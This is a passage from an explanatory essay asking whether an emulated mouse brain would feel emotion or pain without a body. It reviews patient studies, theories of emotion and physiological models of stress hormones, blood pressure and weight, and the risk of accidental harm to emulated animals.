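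Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, and Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, give prediction a larger role. They argue that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the organs and uses the actual signals to correct itself. An emotion is largely the brain's interpretation of what is happening in the body. A much simplified version of the correction is

*e* = *p* + *k*(*s* − *p*)

where *p* is the prediction, *s* is the incoming signal, *k* is how much weight the brain gives to the signal (from 0 to 1) and *e* is the resulting estimate. If a mouse's brain predicts 600 heartbeats a minute, the signal indicates 660 and *k* is 0.5, the estimate is 630.

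Suppose the signal then disappears. If the brain gives the missing signal no weight, *k* falls to 0 and the estimate stays at 600, or at whatever the brain predicts next. If the brain treats the missing signal as a reading of zero, the estimate falls to 300, as though the heart were failing. Prediction theories therefore allow for either a fairly normal emotional life without a body or a severely distorted one, depending on a weight that nobody has measured.

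| Theory | Basis of the feeling | Prediction for a brain without a body |
|---|---|---|
| James | Sensed changes in organs and muscles | It recognises danger but feels little or no fear |
| Cannon | Activity within the brain | Its emotions are about as strong as before |
| Damasio's as-if loop | The brain's maps of the body, which can change without the body | It still has emotions, perhaps weaker or different ones |
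| Seth and Barrett | Predictions about the body, corrected by signals from it | It still has emotions, but they may become distorted |

### Does feeling require a living body?

Damasio and Seth also make a stronger claim, that feelings exist because they let an organism know how well it is keeping its temperature, blood sugar and much else within the narrow limits it needs to survive. For Seth, the need for self-maintenance extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves. A computer program has no such need. If he is right, an emulated mouse probably feels nothing, and giving it a simulated heart wouldn't change that, because a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

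Damasio is more open to the idea of machines with feelings. He and Kingson Man have proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, which would have to look after themselves and might come to have something like feelings. On this version, the important thing is having a body that can be harmed, whether or not it is made of cells.

Functionalists reply that a mental state depends on its causes and effects, not on the material that produces them. If a simulated heart affects an emulated brain exactly as a real heart would, the resulting state has the same causes and effects as a living animal's fear, so they see no reason to deny that it is fear. The storm example doesn't settle the matter, because a simulated pocket calculator really does add even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like addition or wetness.

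Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, defines interoception in machines by what a signal does, not by its physical origin. A robot's battery reading counts only if it represents how close the robot is to its operating limits, influences what the robot does next and helps keep it within those limits. A simulated body could meet this definition. But Candia-Rivera says that meeting it would not imply subjective experience, so the definition supports only the first half of the functionalist argument.

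People with transplanted hearts or insulin pumps still have feelings, which suggests that feeling doesn't require any particular organ to be the original living one. A defender of the living-body view can answer that these people's neurons are still alive. The disagreement is then about whether a neuron's metabolism contributes to feeling other than by affecting the signals the neuron sends. Studies of patients can't settle this because every patient has living neurons, so they can only test what happens when bodily signals are missing.

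### Spinal cord injury

An injury high in the spinal cord blocks sensation from most of the body and cuts the brain's connection to the sympathetic nerves. An injury near the bottom leaves most of both intact. If James was right, people with higher injuries should have weaker emotions.

Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, tested this on 25 men whose spinal cords had been injured 2 to 17 years earlier, five at each of five levels. Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before his injury and a comparable one from afterwards, and to say how the feelings differed.

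| Level of injury | Fear: weaker / same / stronger | Anger: weaker / same / stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | 5 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Upper chest | 5 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Lower chest | 4 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Lower back | 4 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| Base of the spine | 0 / 2 / 3 | 3 / 1 / 1 |

Sexual excitement fell in 24 of the 25 men. Some descriptions sound much like the cold judgement that James predicted. One man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed, out of reach, and was surprised that he wasn't afraid. Another still shouted and swore at injustice, because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but called it "a mental kind of anger". Hohmann took this as an answer to Cannon. If a man can act angry without feeling much anger, Cannon's cats may have done the same, and an emulated mouse might too.

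Sentimentality, which Hohmann describes as weeping or getting a lump in the throat at films and farewells, increased in 23 men and decreased in none. James could explain why this feeling survived, because the nerves that control tears and the throat leave the brain above the spinal cord, but not why it grew. Hohmann suggests that the men may have had a mild, lasting depression, or that adjusting to their injuries had made them more sensitive to their own feelings.

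The men were also comparing their present feelings with memories a median of 11 years old. They had aged since then, and several said they had become more mature or more cautious. Some had earlier told McKelligott, an able-bodied researcher, that little had changed. They explained to Hohmann that he was "one of us" and would understand. They may have been franker with him, or they may have told him what they thought he expected.

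Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to remove these biases. They point out that Hohmann asked for a particularly notable experience from before the injury but only a comparable one from afterwards, which could make the later emotion seem weaker even if nothing had changed. They asked 37 patients, injured between 1 and 9 years earlier, for pairs of experiences that matched in the situation and how much it mattered to them. For each experience, the patients marked which statements on a list applied. Some statements described bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, and others described thoughts and impulses, such as a sense of having no control.

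| | Before injury | After injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, thoughts and impulses (23 patients) | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Fear, bodily sensations | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Anger, thoughts and impulses (32 patients) | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Anger, bodily sensations | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Only the first of these increases was statistically significant. All 37 patients also rated how their emotions had changed, on 20 scales covering the intensity, speed, duration and frequency of five emotions. Average ratings indicated stronger emotion on 18 of the scales, and on 16 among the 14 patients with neck injuries, who had lost the most feedback.

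The checklist doesn't refute James by itself. He expected the thoughts to remain while the feeling faded, so a high score for thoughts and impulses fits his theory too. The patients' own ratings of how intense their feelings were are stronger evidence against him, because the intensity of anger and grief had significantly increased. But injury may have given the patients more to fear and grieve over, which could hide a modest loss of intensity.

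Surprisingly, the scores for bodily sensations didn't fall. Patients with higher injuries did report fewer such sensations during fear, as expected, but some described emotional feelings in parts of the body they could no longer feel. Bermond and colleagues compare these to phantom sensations. They also suggest that spinal reflexes, no longer restrained by the brain, produce stronger sensations in the rest of the body. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* similarly describes a sympathetic system that becomes overexcitable after an injury. We would expect phantom sensations from either Damasio's as-if loop or Barrett's uncorrected predictions.

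When Bermond and colleagues explained at the end that most theories of emotion emphasize bodily feedback, about a fifth of the patients changed their minds about their own emotions. This makes it plausible that Hohmann influenced his interviewees, but it also weakens confidence in the self-ratings that contradict his findings.

Most other studies are closer to Bermond's result than to Hohmann's. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) compared people who had spinal injuries to wheelchair users with other disabilities and to able-bodied people. Those with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, and the team concluded that sensing bodily arousal may strengthen an emotion but is not necessary for it. Bermond and colleagues cite a study in which 29 patients imagined emotional situations and reported no change from before their injuries. In another, 20 men with paralysed arms and legs responded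 to sexual pictures much as 20 able-bodied men did.

There are exceptions. In a 1975 experiment, 24 patients responded to pictures of women, and judges rated the responses of those with neck injuries as less aroused. However, all the patients with neck injuries were in hospital, while most of the others answered at home. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes a more recent experiment in which people with complete injuries had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes, although they recognised emotional faces normally. Their feelings may have been weaker, or only harder to identify without the usual sensations.

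Losing bodily signals does not protect people from pain. More than half of patients with spinal cord injuries have chronic pain caused by damage to the nervous system, according to *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions and implications for treatment*. The pain can seem to come from parts of the body below the injury. Activity in surviving pain pathways probably helps maintain it, and the brain's reorganisation after losing so much input may too. This is the most worrying human evidence about an emulation with missing inputs, because it suggests that losing input from the body can itself lead to pain. But the injury also damages nerve tissue, and leaving inputs out of a model would not reproduce that damage.

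Life after such an injury isn't necessarily unhappy. In a study summarised by NEJM Clinician, which compared 30 men with spinal injuries to 11 without, the injured men rated their quality of life as better than normal. They had lived with their injuries for many years (28 on average for those with high injuries), so the result reflects adaptation, and perhaps the survival of those who coped best.

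### Pure autonomic failure

In pure autonomic failure, autonomic nerves outside the brain degenerate, usually from middle age onwards. When something frightening happens, patients' hearts don't speed up and their palms don't sweat. The brain and the ability to move are largely unaffected, so the disease comes closer than a spinal injury to removing only the organs' contribution to emotion.

Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2001), in *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states*, scanned the brains of people with this disease. They tested a theory that one brainstem region tracks the body's state automatically, while regions of the cortex, including the cingulate, map how that state changes with experience. Activity in these regions differed between patients and healthy people, and the patients' emotional responses were subtly impaired.

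A year later, Critchley and colleagues turned to learned fear in *Fear Conditioning in Humans* (2002). They scanned patients and healthy people who were learning which images signalled something unpleasant, and masked some of the images so that nobody consciously saw them. In healthy people, the amygdala responded to both seen and unseen threats, while the insula's response depended on awareness. Both regions responded less in the patients. This agrees with the mouse experiments in which a faster heartbeat increased activity in the insula. But a scan doesn't measure how afraid someone feels, so the patients could still have felt normal fear.

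Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, gave patients with the same disease psychological tests. The patients did as well as healthy people at recognising facial expressions, working out what others were thinking and making decisions in a gambling game. The gambling result counts against Damasio's argument, based on the same game, that bodily responses guide people away from bad choices. The patients did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on a person's own feelings. Heims and colleagues say this difference needs further validation.

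They suggest that the patients learned how to respond while their nerves still worked, and that as-if representations in the brain now support those responses. This would reconcile the results with Damasio's theory, but the tests don't distinguish this explanation from Cannon's view that bodily feedback was never necessary. Most of the tests also don't measure feeling, since someone could recognise a frightened face without being able to feel fear.

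In *Pure Autonomic Failure*, a note to her book on emotion, Barrett concludes that these patients have normal feelings or at most very subtle impairments. She thinks their feelings rest mainly on "interoceptive predictions" that the body no longer corrects. If so, uncorrected predictions can sustain normal or nearly normal feelings for years. That makes her theory less alarming for an emulation than it first appears, but she and Cannon would then expect these patients to report much the same feelings.

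Stronger bodily reactions may have the opposite effect. In postural tachycardia syndrome, the heart races when a person stands up. Gray, Mathias and Critchley studied patients with this syndrome in *Functional MRI investigations of emotional processing and autonomic responses*. These patients tend to be more anxious and depressed than healthy people. The racing heart may contribute to the anxiety, but so may living with a disabling illness, and anxiety questionnaires often count a pounding heart as a symptom.

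### Paralysis and locked-in syndrome

James included the muscles in his theory, so losing movement should also weaken emotion. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* cites a patient who reported normal feelings after Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, paralysed their face. People born with facial paralysis also seem to have normal emotions. In these cases, though, the rest of the body could still respond.

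Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme loss of movement. It usually follows a stroke in the front of the pons, in the brainstem. The stroke cuts the fibres that carry commands to the muscles. The patient is awake and can think, but may be able to move only the eyes. Patients who communicate by blinking or looking at letters describe joy, sadness and frustration, and many who have lived with the condition for years say they are happy.

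Damasio notes that some of these patients seem surprisingly calm given their situation. He suggests that the brain can no longer use the body to produce strong emotions, which would partly support James's theory. But people adapt to other severe disabilities too, so the calm may have nothing to do with lost bodily feedback.

Locked-in patients only partly resemble a brain-only emulation. They often still have sensation from the body, including pain, as well as a heart, hormones and a vagus nerve. An emulation with virtual limbs is in nearly the opposite position, because it can move but receives nothing from its organs. Locked-in syndrome does show that someone can suffer without being able to withdraw, cry out or guard an injury.

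### Pain after damage to the insula

The insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala are active in many brain scans of people in pain, and researchers have often treated them as the source of pain's unpleasantness. These regions also help to sense and regulate the body. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes tests on a man known as Roger. An infection at the age of 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, on both sides of the brain.

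On four separate days, Roger put one hand into circulating water at 0°C for as long as he could bear. Before each trial, he put the same hand into comfortably warm water. A curtain hid the hand, and nobody told him which tank he would get. Throughout, he rated either the intensity of the pain or its unpleasantness. Because he had severe amnesia, the experimenters repeated the instructions every 30 seconds.

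Roger's ratings reached the maximum in three cold-water trials and 8.7 out of 10 in the fourth, but stayed near zero in warm water. In the cold trials, he shouted, grimaced and pulled his hand out after an average of 87 seconds. His heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose. A comparison group of 29 healthy men kept their hands in for an average of 185 seconds, with a standard deviation of 107, so Roger's time was about 0.9 standard deviations below their average. This is low but not extraordinary, and the men were 29 years old on average while Roger was 55. His ratings were more unusual, well above the group's 75th percentile.

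Feinstein and colleagues conclude that these regions are not necessary for the suffering in pain, and may do more to restrain it than to produce it. Roger's case is strong evidence that pain is possible without them. It is weaker evidence about how a healthy brain produces pain, because his brain had 27 years to reorganise. A small piece of his left insula also survived, though earlier work suggested that it was disconnected from the rest of the brain.

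In other patients, damage in this area can sometimes remove the unpleasantness. People with pain asymbolia recognise that a stimulus is painful but barely react to it emotionally. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases, often with damage to the insula and neighbouring regions. A 1988 study examined six of these patients soon after strokes on one side of the brain. Roger's damage was older and included more of the insula, so time to recover, or injury to the neighbouring regions, may explain why he differed from them.

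We can learn little from Roger's case about life without a body, because his spinal cord, nerves and organs were intact, and signals from his hand still reached the brainstem, thalamus and sensory cortex. But his case is evidence against theories that place all feeling in the brain's highest maps of the body. An emulation that reproduced those maps poorly might still feel pain, if emulations can feel anything.

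A woman known as S.M., who lacks a working amygdala, does not fear snakes, horror films or even threats to her life. Costandi's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients*, a news report in *Nature*, reports that she felt fear for the first time since childhood when experimenters asked her to inhale air containing a large amount of carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. A change in her body started this fear, rather than amplifying one that her brain had already begun. An emulation without blood chemistry could not panic in this way unless engineers supplied the carbon dioxide signal.

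### Volunteers with inflammation or altered cortisol

Experiments on healthy volunteers can change one signal at a time, and they measure pain more directly than most patient studies do. Within a few hours of a small injection of endotoxin, which triggers cytokine release, volunteers tend to feel ill and report pain at a lower pressure than before. Cytokines can therefore increase pain in people, as they appear to in rodents. Some of this effect probably occurs in nerve endings in the skin and muscle, so an emulated brain would not reproduce that part even if it received realistic cytokine signals.

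The effects of cortisol are less simple. Volunteers given a drug that suppresses cortisol production became more sensitive to mechanical pain, but their pain built up less when the stimulus was repeated. Experiments that raise cortisol have had mixed results. An emulation without stress hormones might therefore feel some pains more and others less. However, the volunteers' cortisol was only lowered, and only for hours. Suppressing it also makes the brain and pituitary release more CRH and ACTH, which could have contributed to the extra sensitivity.

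### Which predictions survive?

None of these people had lost all bodily feedback. Even a complete spinal cord injury in the neck spares the vagus nerve, and the blood still carries hormones and cytokines to the brain. In pure autonomic failure, the organs still work but no longer respond normally to emotion, so a patient's brain is more like an emulation with fixed bodily inputs than one with no inputs. These patients have nearly normal emotions, which is some reason to think that fixed inputs would do limited harm to an emulation's feelings.

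All these brains also developed in bodies that could send at least most of the usual signals. This would matter a great deal for a brain model that developed without a body, but less for an emulation copied from an adult mouse, whose brain would have developed in one. The patients also had years to adjust, and a copied brain would not have that time.

James's strong prediction, that emotion fades to a cold judgement without bodily feedback, is wrong, because too many people with little feedback report strong feelings. A weaker version, in which the body amplifies or prolongs an emotion, remains plausible. Several of Hohmann's men said that their fear passed more quickly than before, and fear was one of only two emotions that Bermond's patients rated as shorter. Bermond's result is only a hint, because it was not significant and did not appear among the patients with neck injuries, but it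 agrees with the evidence that breathing helps a mouse to stay frozen.

Cannon was right that much of emotion survives a large loss of feedback, but S.M.'s panic and the endotoxin experiments show that bodily signals can also cause fear and increase pain. Damasio's as-if loop and Barrett's uncorrected predictions can both explain why the patients' emotions persist. No test has yet clearly favoured either theory over Cannon's simpler account, although phantom sensations are slight evidence for both. The evidence for severe distortion, the most troubling possibility for an emulation, comes mainly from chronic pain after spinal injury, which nerve damage could also explain.

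Even *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems*, which bases consciousness on rhythms shared by brain and body, accepts that a person with a complete injury at the top of the spinal cord is fully aware and has emotions. It proposes that the injury changes only the content of their experience. A brain that had also lost its vagal and hormonal signals would be a harder test, but no patient has been both in that condition and able to describe it.

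## Could a simulated body restore the signals and the feedback?

Engineers could give an emulated mouse a simulated heart, adrenal glands and metabolism, and connect them to the brain model in both directions. In principle, this would restore both the bodily markers and the feedback. But most of the debate over how much body an emulation needs concerns whether a copied person would still be the same person, not whether a copied animal would suffer.

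### How much body is enough?

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulated body that translates between neural signals and the surroundings and tracks any bodily state that affects the brain. They distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost exactly like the original.

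Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations need only an adequate simulated body, so they don't expect the body to be a major obstacle. The model would have to represent some hormones, nutrients, salts and dissolved gases, and possibly immune signals. The human body contains perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules involved in metabolism, and most of their levels change over seconds or longer. Calculating those levels should therefore be easy compared with simulating a brain. For hunger and eating, they suggest simple models of nutrients and hormones.

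Knowing what to calculate is harder. Sandberg told Gizmodo that researchers can map which neurons have receptors for a hormone, but that the "headache" is finding out what affects the hormone's production.

Commands also have to get from the brain to the organs. A scan of the brain alone would miss whatever the spinal cord has learned, and perhaps information in the autonomic ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells that relay commands to the organs. Engineers could attach a generic spinal cord, but Sandberg and Bostrom, writing about movement, warn that the emulation might need months of its own time to adapt, with its body essentially paralysed until then. A badly matched cord might also turn a mild command to the heart into a strong one.

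An adequate body in this sense might let a mouse walk, eat and learn while it constantly felt ill. Unlike a person, the mouse could not complain that its simulated body felt wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulated person or other mammal may need convincing surroundings only when its lasting mental health matters. The same condition should apply to bodies.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the dispute as one about identity and cite McKenzie (2022) for both positions. One side argues that hormones and other body chemistry constantly influence experience, so a faithful copy of a person's temperament and drives may need that person's own chemistry. The other side replies that identity depends on long-term memories and personality, which the brain stores, whereas hormonal influences and moods are temporary.

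*Embodied Brain*, an essay in favour of preserving brains without bodies, develops the reply by separating traits, such as shyness or curiosity, from states, such as an episode of depression. It argues that organs other than the brain affect only states. For example, people whose thyroid glands fail often become depressed and have memory problems. Medication can reverse this, and few patients worry that it has turned them into someone else.

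This may be right about identity, but it doesn't settle the question of welfare, because pain, fear and nausea are states rather than traits. An hour of agony may leave a mouse's traits unchanged and still be terrible for the mouse. The thyroid example supports simulating the body, because a patient who lacks the hormone is still the same person, but their depression is a good reason to replace it.

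The essay also says that there is no real case of someone losing or replacing all sensory and motor connections at once. Nor is there a case of someone losing or replacing all the signals from the organs at once, so the fact that people cope well without one organ or nerve is weak evidence of how an emulation would cope without any of them.

### A model of the stress hormones

*Origin of ultradian pulsatility in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis* (Walker, Terry and Lightman, 2010) uses a model to explain why corticosterone rises and falls roughly every hour. The model covers only the pituitary and adrenal glands and takes the amount of corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) from the brain as given. This suits an emulation, which could supply the CRH signal but lacks the glands.

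Lombard, Upton and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, fitted a simpler version to hormone measurements from ten healthy people. With the symbols slightly simplified, its two equations are

d*A*/d*t* = Φ*K*₁ᵐ / [*K*₁ᵐ + *C*(*t* − *τ*)ᵐ] − *g*₁*A*

d*C*/d*t* = *αA*ⁿ / (*K*₂ⁿ + *A*ⁿ) − *g*₂*C*

The terms are:

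- *A* is the level of ACTH, the pituitary hormone, and *C* is the level of cortisol (corticosterone in a mouse).
- Φ is the CRH drive from the brain.
- *K*₁ is the level of cortisol that halves the release of ACTH.
- *K*₂ is the level of ACTH at which the adrenal gland works at half its maximum rate, and *α* is that maximum rate.
- *m* and *n* set how steeply the glands respond.
- *τ* is the delay before cortisol reduces the release of ACTH.
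- *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the rates at which the body removes each hormone.

In the first equation, CRH raises ACTH, and cortisol from *τ* minutes earlier suppresses it. In the second, ACTH raises cortisol, but only up to a limit.

If *m*, *n*, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are all 1, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are both 10, and *α* is 20, then a CRH drive of 20 keeps both hormones steady at a level of 10. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from an animal. If the drive jumps to 75 and stays there, ACTH release immediately rises from 10 to 37.5. The extra ACTH makes the adrenal gland produce more corticosterone, which after the delay begins to restrain the pituitary. ACTH eventually settles at 30 and corticosterone at 15.

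The brain's command has almost quadrupled, but corticosterone has risen by only half. Even an enormous command could not push corticosterone above 20, because the adrenal gland has a maximum rate of secretion. A moderate rise in corticosterone could therefore mask a very large increase in the command.

With steeper responses and a long enough delay, the hormones keep pulsing even though CRH is constant. Walker et al. and Lombard et al. both found that this happens only when CRH is at an intermediate level. When CRH is held lower or higher than that, the hormones settle at steady low or high levels, respectively.

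Animal experiments support much of this. Sheep still release cortisol in pulses after surgeons disconnect the hypothalamus from the pituitary. *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* describes a direct test in rats in which a constant infusion of CRH restored pulses of ACTH and corticosterone. Very low doses had no detectable effect, and very high doses disrupted the pulses.

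The cause of the pulses is still uncertain. Walker and colleagues' simulated hormone traces assume delays of about 9 to 15 minutes, but *Onset, timing, and exposure therapy of stress disorders* cites rat experiments in which the adrenal gland responded to ACTH within 3 to 6 minutes. Churilov and Milton (2022), in *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis*, propose instead that the pituitary itself releases ACTH in pulses. Their model pulses even with no delay, and it responds to regular and daily changes in CRH much as the delay models do. Matching a healthy animal's hormones therefore wouldn't show that engineers had chosen the right mechanism, and the models might still respond differently to an abnormal command from an emulated brain.

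### When the command stays high

To imitate heart surgery, Lombard and colleagues simulated long rises in CRH that reached the same height but had different shapes:

- When CRH rose quickly, stayed high for the length of the operation and then fell, cortisol made one large surge and slowly returned to its normal rhythm.
- When CRH built up gradually during the operation and then fell, cortisol rose less and its pulses returned sooner.
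- When CRH built up gradually and stayed high after the operation, cortisol kept pulsing around a raised level.

Real patients show all three patterns, though Lombard and colleagues compared only their general shapes. They also assumed that surgery affects these hormones only through CRH, but inflammation and sympathetic nerves can act on the adrenal gland directly.

For shorter stresses, the time of day mattered a great deal. The same rise in CRH changed cortisol most when cortisol was at its daily low and least when it was at its daily peak. Longer stresses had larger effects, but only up to about an hour. If a mouse's glands behave the same way, simulated corticosterone would not reliably distinguish one hour of distress from three.

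The model is also likely to fail over longer periods. In the mice whose CRH neurons researchers activated for 21 days, resting corticosterone was only slightly higher than in controls. With fixed values for *α* and the other constants, the equations can't represent glands that gradually respond less. Engineers would need to let those constants change. They would also need to fit them to mice, because timing varies between species. Human cortisol pulses, for example, last two to three times as long as the corticosterone pulses in rats.

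Both research teams treat CRH as an outside input, so they leave out corticosterone's effect on CRH neurons. If the model were joined to an emulated brain with the right receptors, corticosterone would reach those neurons and change the CRH signal they send next, so the combined system might behave differently from either part alone. Φ is in arbitrary units, so someone would have to decide how much CRH drive a given firing rate represents. If they set the conversion too high, a calm emulated mouse could have permanently high corticosterone. Such levels made real mice without adrenal glands more anxious.

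### Blood pressure

*Identifying physiological origins of baroreflex dysfunction in salt-sensitive hypertension in the Dahl SS rat* (Bugenhagen, Cowley and Beard, 2010) models the reflex that adjusts a rat's heart rate to its blood pressure. In the model, pressure stretches the wall of the aorta, which makes pressure sensors fire. Their firing determines the activity of the sympathetic and vagal nerves, which release chemicals that speed up or slow down the heart's pacemaker. The team fitted the model to telemetry recordings from two strains of rat on low-salt and high-salt diets.

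In an emulation, the brain would replace the middle of this chain. The simulated sensors would send signals to the emulated medulla, and its commands would go to the simulated pacemaker. However, the rat model calculates heart rate from recorded blood pressure. It doesn't calculate how a change in heart rate would alter the pressure, so engineers would have to add a model of the heart's pumping and the blood vessels. The simplest version is

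*P* = *fVR*

where *P* is the average pressure, *f* is heart rate, *V* is the volume of blood pumped per beat and *R* is the resistance of the vessels. Suppose something frightens the mouse, and its brain raises *f* from 600 beats a minute to 660. If *V* and *R* stay the same, pressure rises from 100 mmHg to 110. The sensors then fire more and the medulla weakens its command.

In a real animal, *V* and *R* change too, because a fast heart has less time to fill and sympathetic nerves narrow some vessels. A model that left this out could send the brain signals of normal pressure when a real mouse's pressure would be dangerously low. A model fitted to rats would also need new values for mice, whose hearts beat much faster.

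### From uneaten food to lost weight

Guo and Hall (2009), in *Estimating the Continuous-Time Dynamics of Energy and Fat Metabolism in Mice*, treated weight change as the result of an energy budget, with fat counted separately from other tissue:

*ρ*₁ d*F*/d*t* + *ρ*₂ d*L*/d*t* = *I* − *E*

Here *F* is the mass of fat, *L* is the mass of everything else, and *I* and *E* are the energy the mouse takes in and uses each day. A gram of fat stores about 9.4 kilocalories (*ρ*₁), and a gram of other tissue stores about 1.8 (*ρ*₂), largely because it contains so much water.

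Energy balance alone doesn't determine how much of each tissue the mouse loses. Guo and Hall found that the masses of fat and other tissue in male mice of one common strain followed a single curve as the animals gained and lost weight. If *s* is the slope of that curve, the mouse loses *s* grams of other tissue for every gram of fat, and its weight *W* changes by

d*W*/d*t* = (1 + *s*)(*I* − *E*) / (*ρ*₁ + *sρ*₂)

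Suppose pain makes an emulated mouse eat only 8 kilocalories of virtual food a day while it uses 12. If *s* is 0.2, meaning the mouse loses 0.2 grams of other tissue for each gram of fat, it loses about 0.4 grams of fat and 0.1 grams of other tissue on the first day, or 0.5 grams in total. If *s* is 2, as it might be in a leaner mouse, it loses 0.3 grams of fat and 0.6 grams of other tissue, or 0.9 grams in total. The leaner mouse loses almost twice as much weight from the same shortage of food.

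The 2009 method uses measurements of weight and food intake to estimate how much energy a mouse used. An emulation needs to do the reverse and predict weight from food intake and energy use. In *Predicting Changes of Body Weight, Body Fat, Energy Expenditure and Metabolic Fuel Selection in C57BL/6 Mice* (2011), Guo and Hall added equations for energy use, which depends on the mouse's tissues, its activity and the energy needed to digest food. As the mouse shrinks and eats less, it uses less energy, so its weight loss gradually slows.

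With such a model, an emulated mouse that refused food would eventually lose enough weight to reach a limit for ending an experiment. But Guo and Hall studied healthy mice with unlimited food, so their equations may not fit a mouse that is ill or in pain. The equations also leave out the brain's command to produce heat, which engineers would need to include in *E*. Without it, an emulated mouse that was trying to keep warm would use no more energy than a comfortable one.

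### What current virtual animals contain

Current virtual animals have none of these systems. Zanichelli and colleagues name two programs that engineers could use to build virtual bodies, OpenSim and MuJoCo. OpenSim models muscles and skeletons, and MuJoCo calculates how bodies move and touch things.

NeuroMechFly v2, which Wang-Chen and colleagues published in 2024, is a newer version of the body model that Eon Systems used. It added vision, smell, sticky feet for climbing and feedback to the controller about the fly's movements. The simulated fly can follow an odour, but it has no gut or energy store that would make it hungry.

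In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to move a virtual rat's body the way real rats move. The network's activity predicted activity in two movement-related regions of the real rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' movements did. This is evidence about how brains control movement, but the network isn't an emulated brain, and the virtual rat has no heart, hormones or metabolism.

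Engineers would therefore have to join the hormone, blood pressure and energy models to a virtual body themselves. The connections matter as much as the parts. For example, running should use energy and widen the blood vessels in the muscles, and a cold virtual room should cool the mouse's skin.

### What can a simulated organ reveal?

Suppose a simulated heart responds only to the brain's commands. Anyone with a complete record of those commands and a copy of the heart model could calculate the heart rate without measuring it, so the heart rate provides no information about the brain beyond what is already in the commands.

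Information theory expresses this as an inequality. If *B* is the brain's activity, *U* is the full record of its commands and *H* is the state of the organ, then

*I*(*B*; *H*) ≤ *I*(*B*; *U*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Some organ models also take in virtual food or random variation, and their state will reflect those inputs as well. But the engineers supplied those inputs and can look them up.

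A simulated organ's response usually gives less information than the commands the organ receives. Suppose, for simplicity, that heart rate is 500 beats a minute, plus the sympathetic command, minus the vagal one. A sympathetic command of 100 with no vagal command gives 600 beats a minute, and so does a sympathetic command of 150 with a vagal command of 50. Heart rate alone therefore can't distinguish the first case from the second, in which both branches are strongly active and opposing each other, as they may be in a frightened animal that is freezing.

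Researchers measure a living mouse's heart rate partly because they can't easily read all the commands that control it. In an emulation they can, so adding a simulated heart just to measure its rate would be a roundabout way to study the brain.

Simulated organs could still be useful to an observer. They summarise the past, since weight reflects days of eating and corticosterone reflects the last hour or so of commands. A running average of the commands could provide much the same summary, but not in units that anyone has measured in living animals. A simulated heart rate of 650 beats a minute can be compared with recordings from real mice after surgery, and a simulated weight with the limits that laboratories already use. These comparisons are only as good as the organ model, and the model can't make an ambiguous marker specific to pain.

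The comparison could also test the emulation. If an operation raises heart rate in living mice but a simulated version doesn't raise it in an emulated mouse, the brain, the heart or the connection between them would be wrong. A correct heart rate would be weaker evidence that the brain was right, especially if engineers had adjusted the heart model until the numbers matched. The Carboncopies Foundation made a similar objection to Eon's fly, whose ready-made walking body could hide errors in the brain.

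An observer can learn something new about the brain from the simulated organs only if the organs change the brain. Candia-Rivera makes a similar distinction for machines, between internal variables that influence what the machine does and readings that someone merely monitors. If a simulated heart sends signals back to the brain, a frightened mouse may become more frightened, and its brain activity will show the change. The heart rate still results from the brain's commands, but the heart's signals have changed those commands.

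### Could a body bring suffering back?

An organ model that only displays its output can't make an emulated mouse feel worse, because it sends nothing back to the brain. Its output may also be wrong. Without blood pressure signals, for instance, the brain might keep signaling for a fast heartbeat that a living animal would have corrected. Engineers may have to restore the feedback to get realistic markers, which would also restore whatever the feedback adds to pain and fear.

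The experiments on living animals suggest that a simulated body would add something. A racing heart made mice more anxious in risky places, and corticosterone in the amygdala made rats more sensitive to pain from the gut. A simulated immune system could make an emulated mouse feel ill, which might otherwise be impossible. Sandberg told Gizmodo that leaving out the fluttering of a nervous stomach would change how fear feels to an emulation. According to the article, this might sometimes be a good thing.

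A simulated body also creates new ways to harm a mouse by accident. If the body has a realistic metabolism, the mouse can starve when a programmer forgets to supply virtual food. If the program ran ten times faster than real time, the mouse would go two days without food in less than five hours, possibly overnight when nobody was watching.

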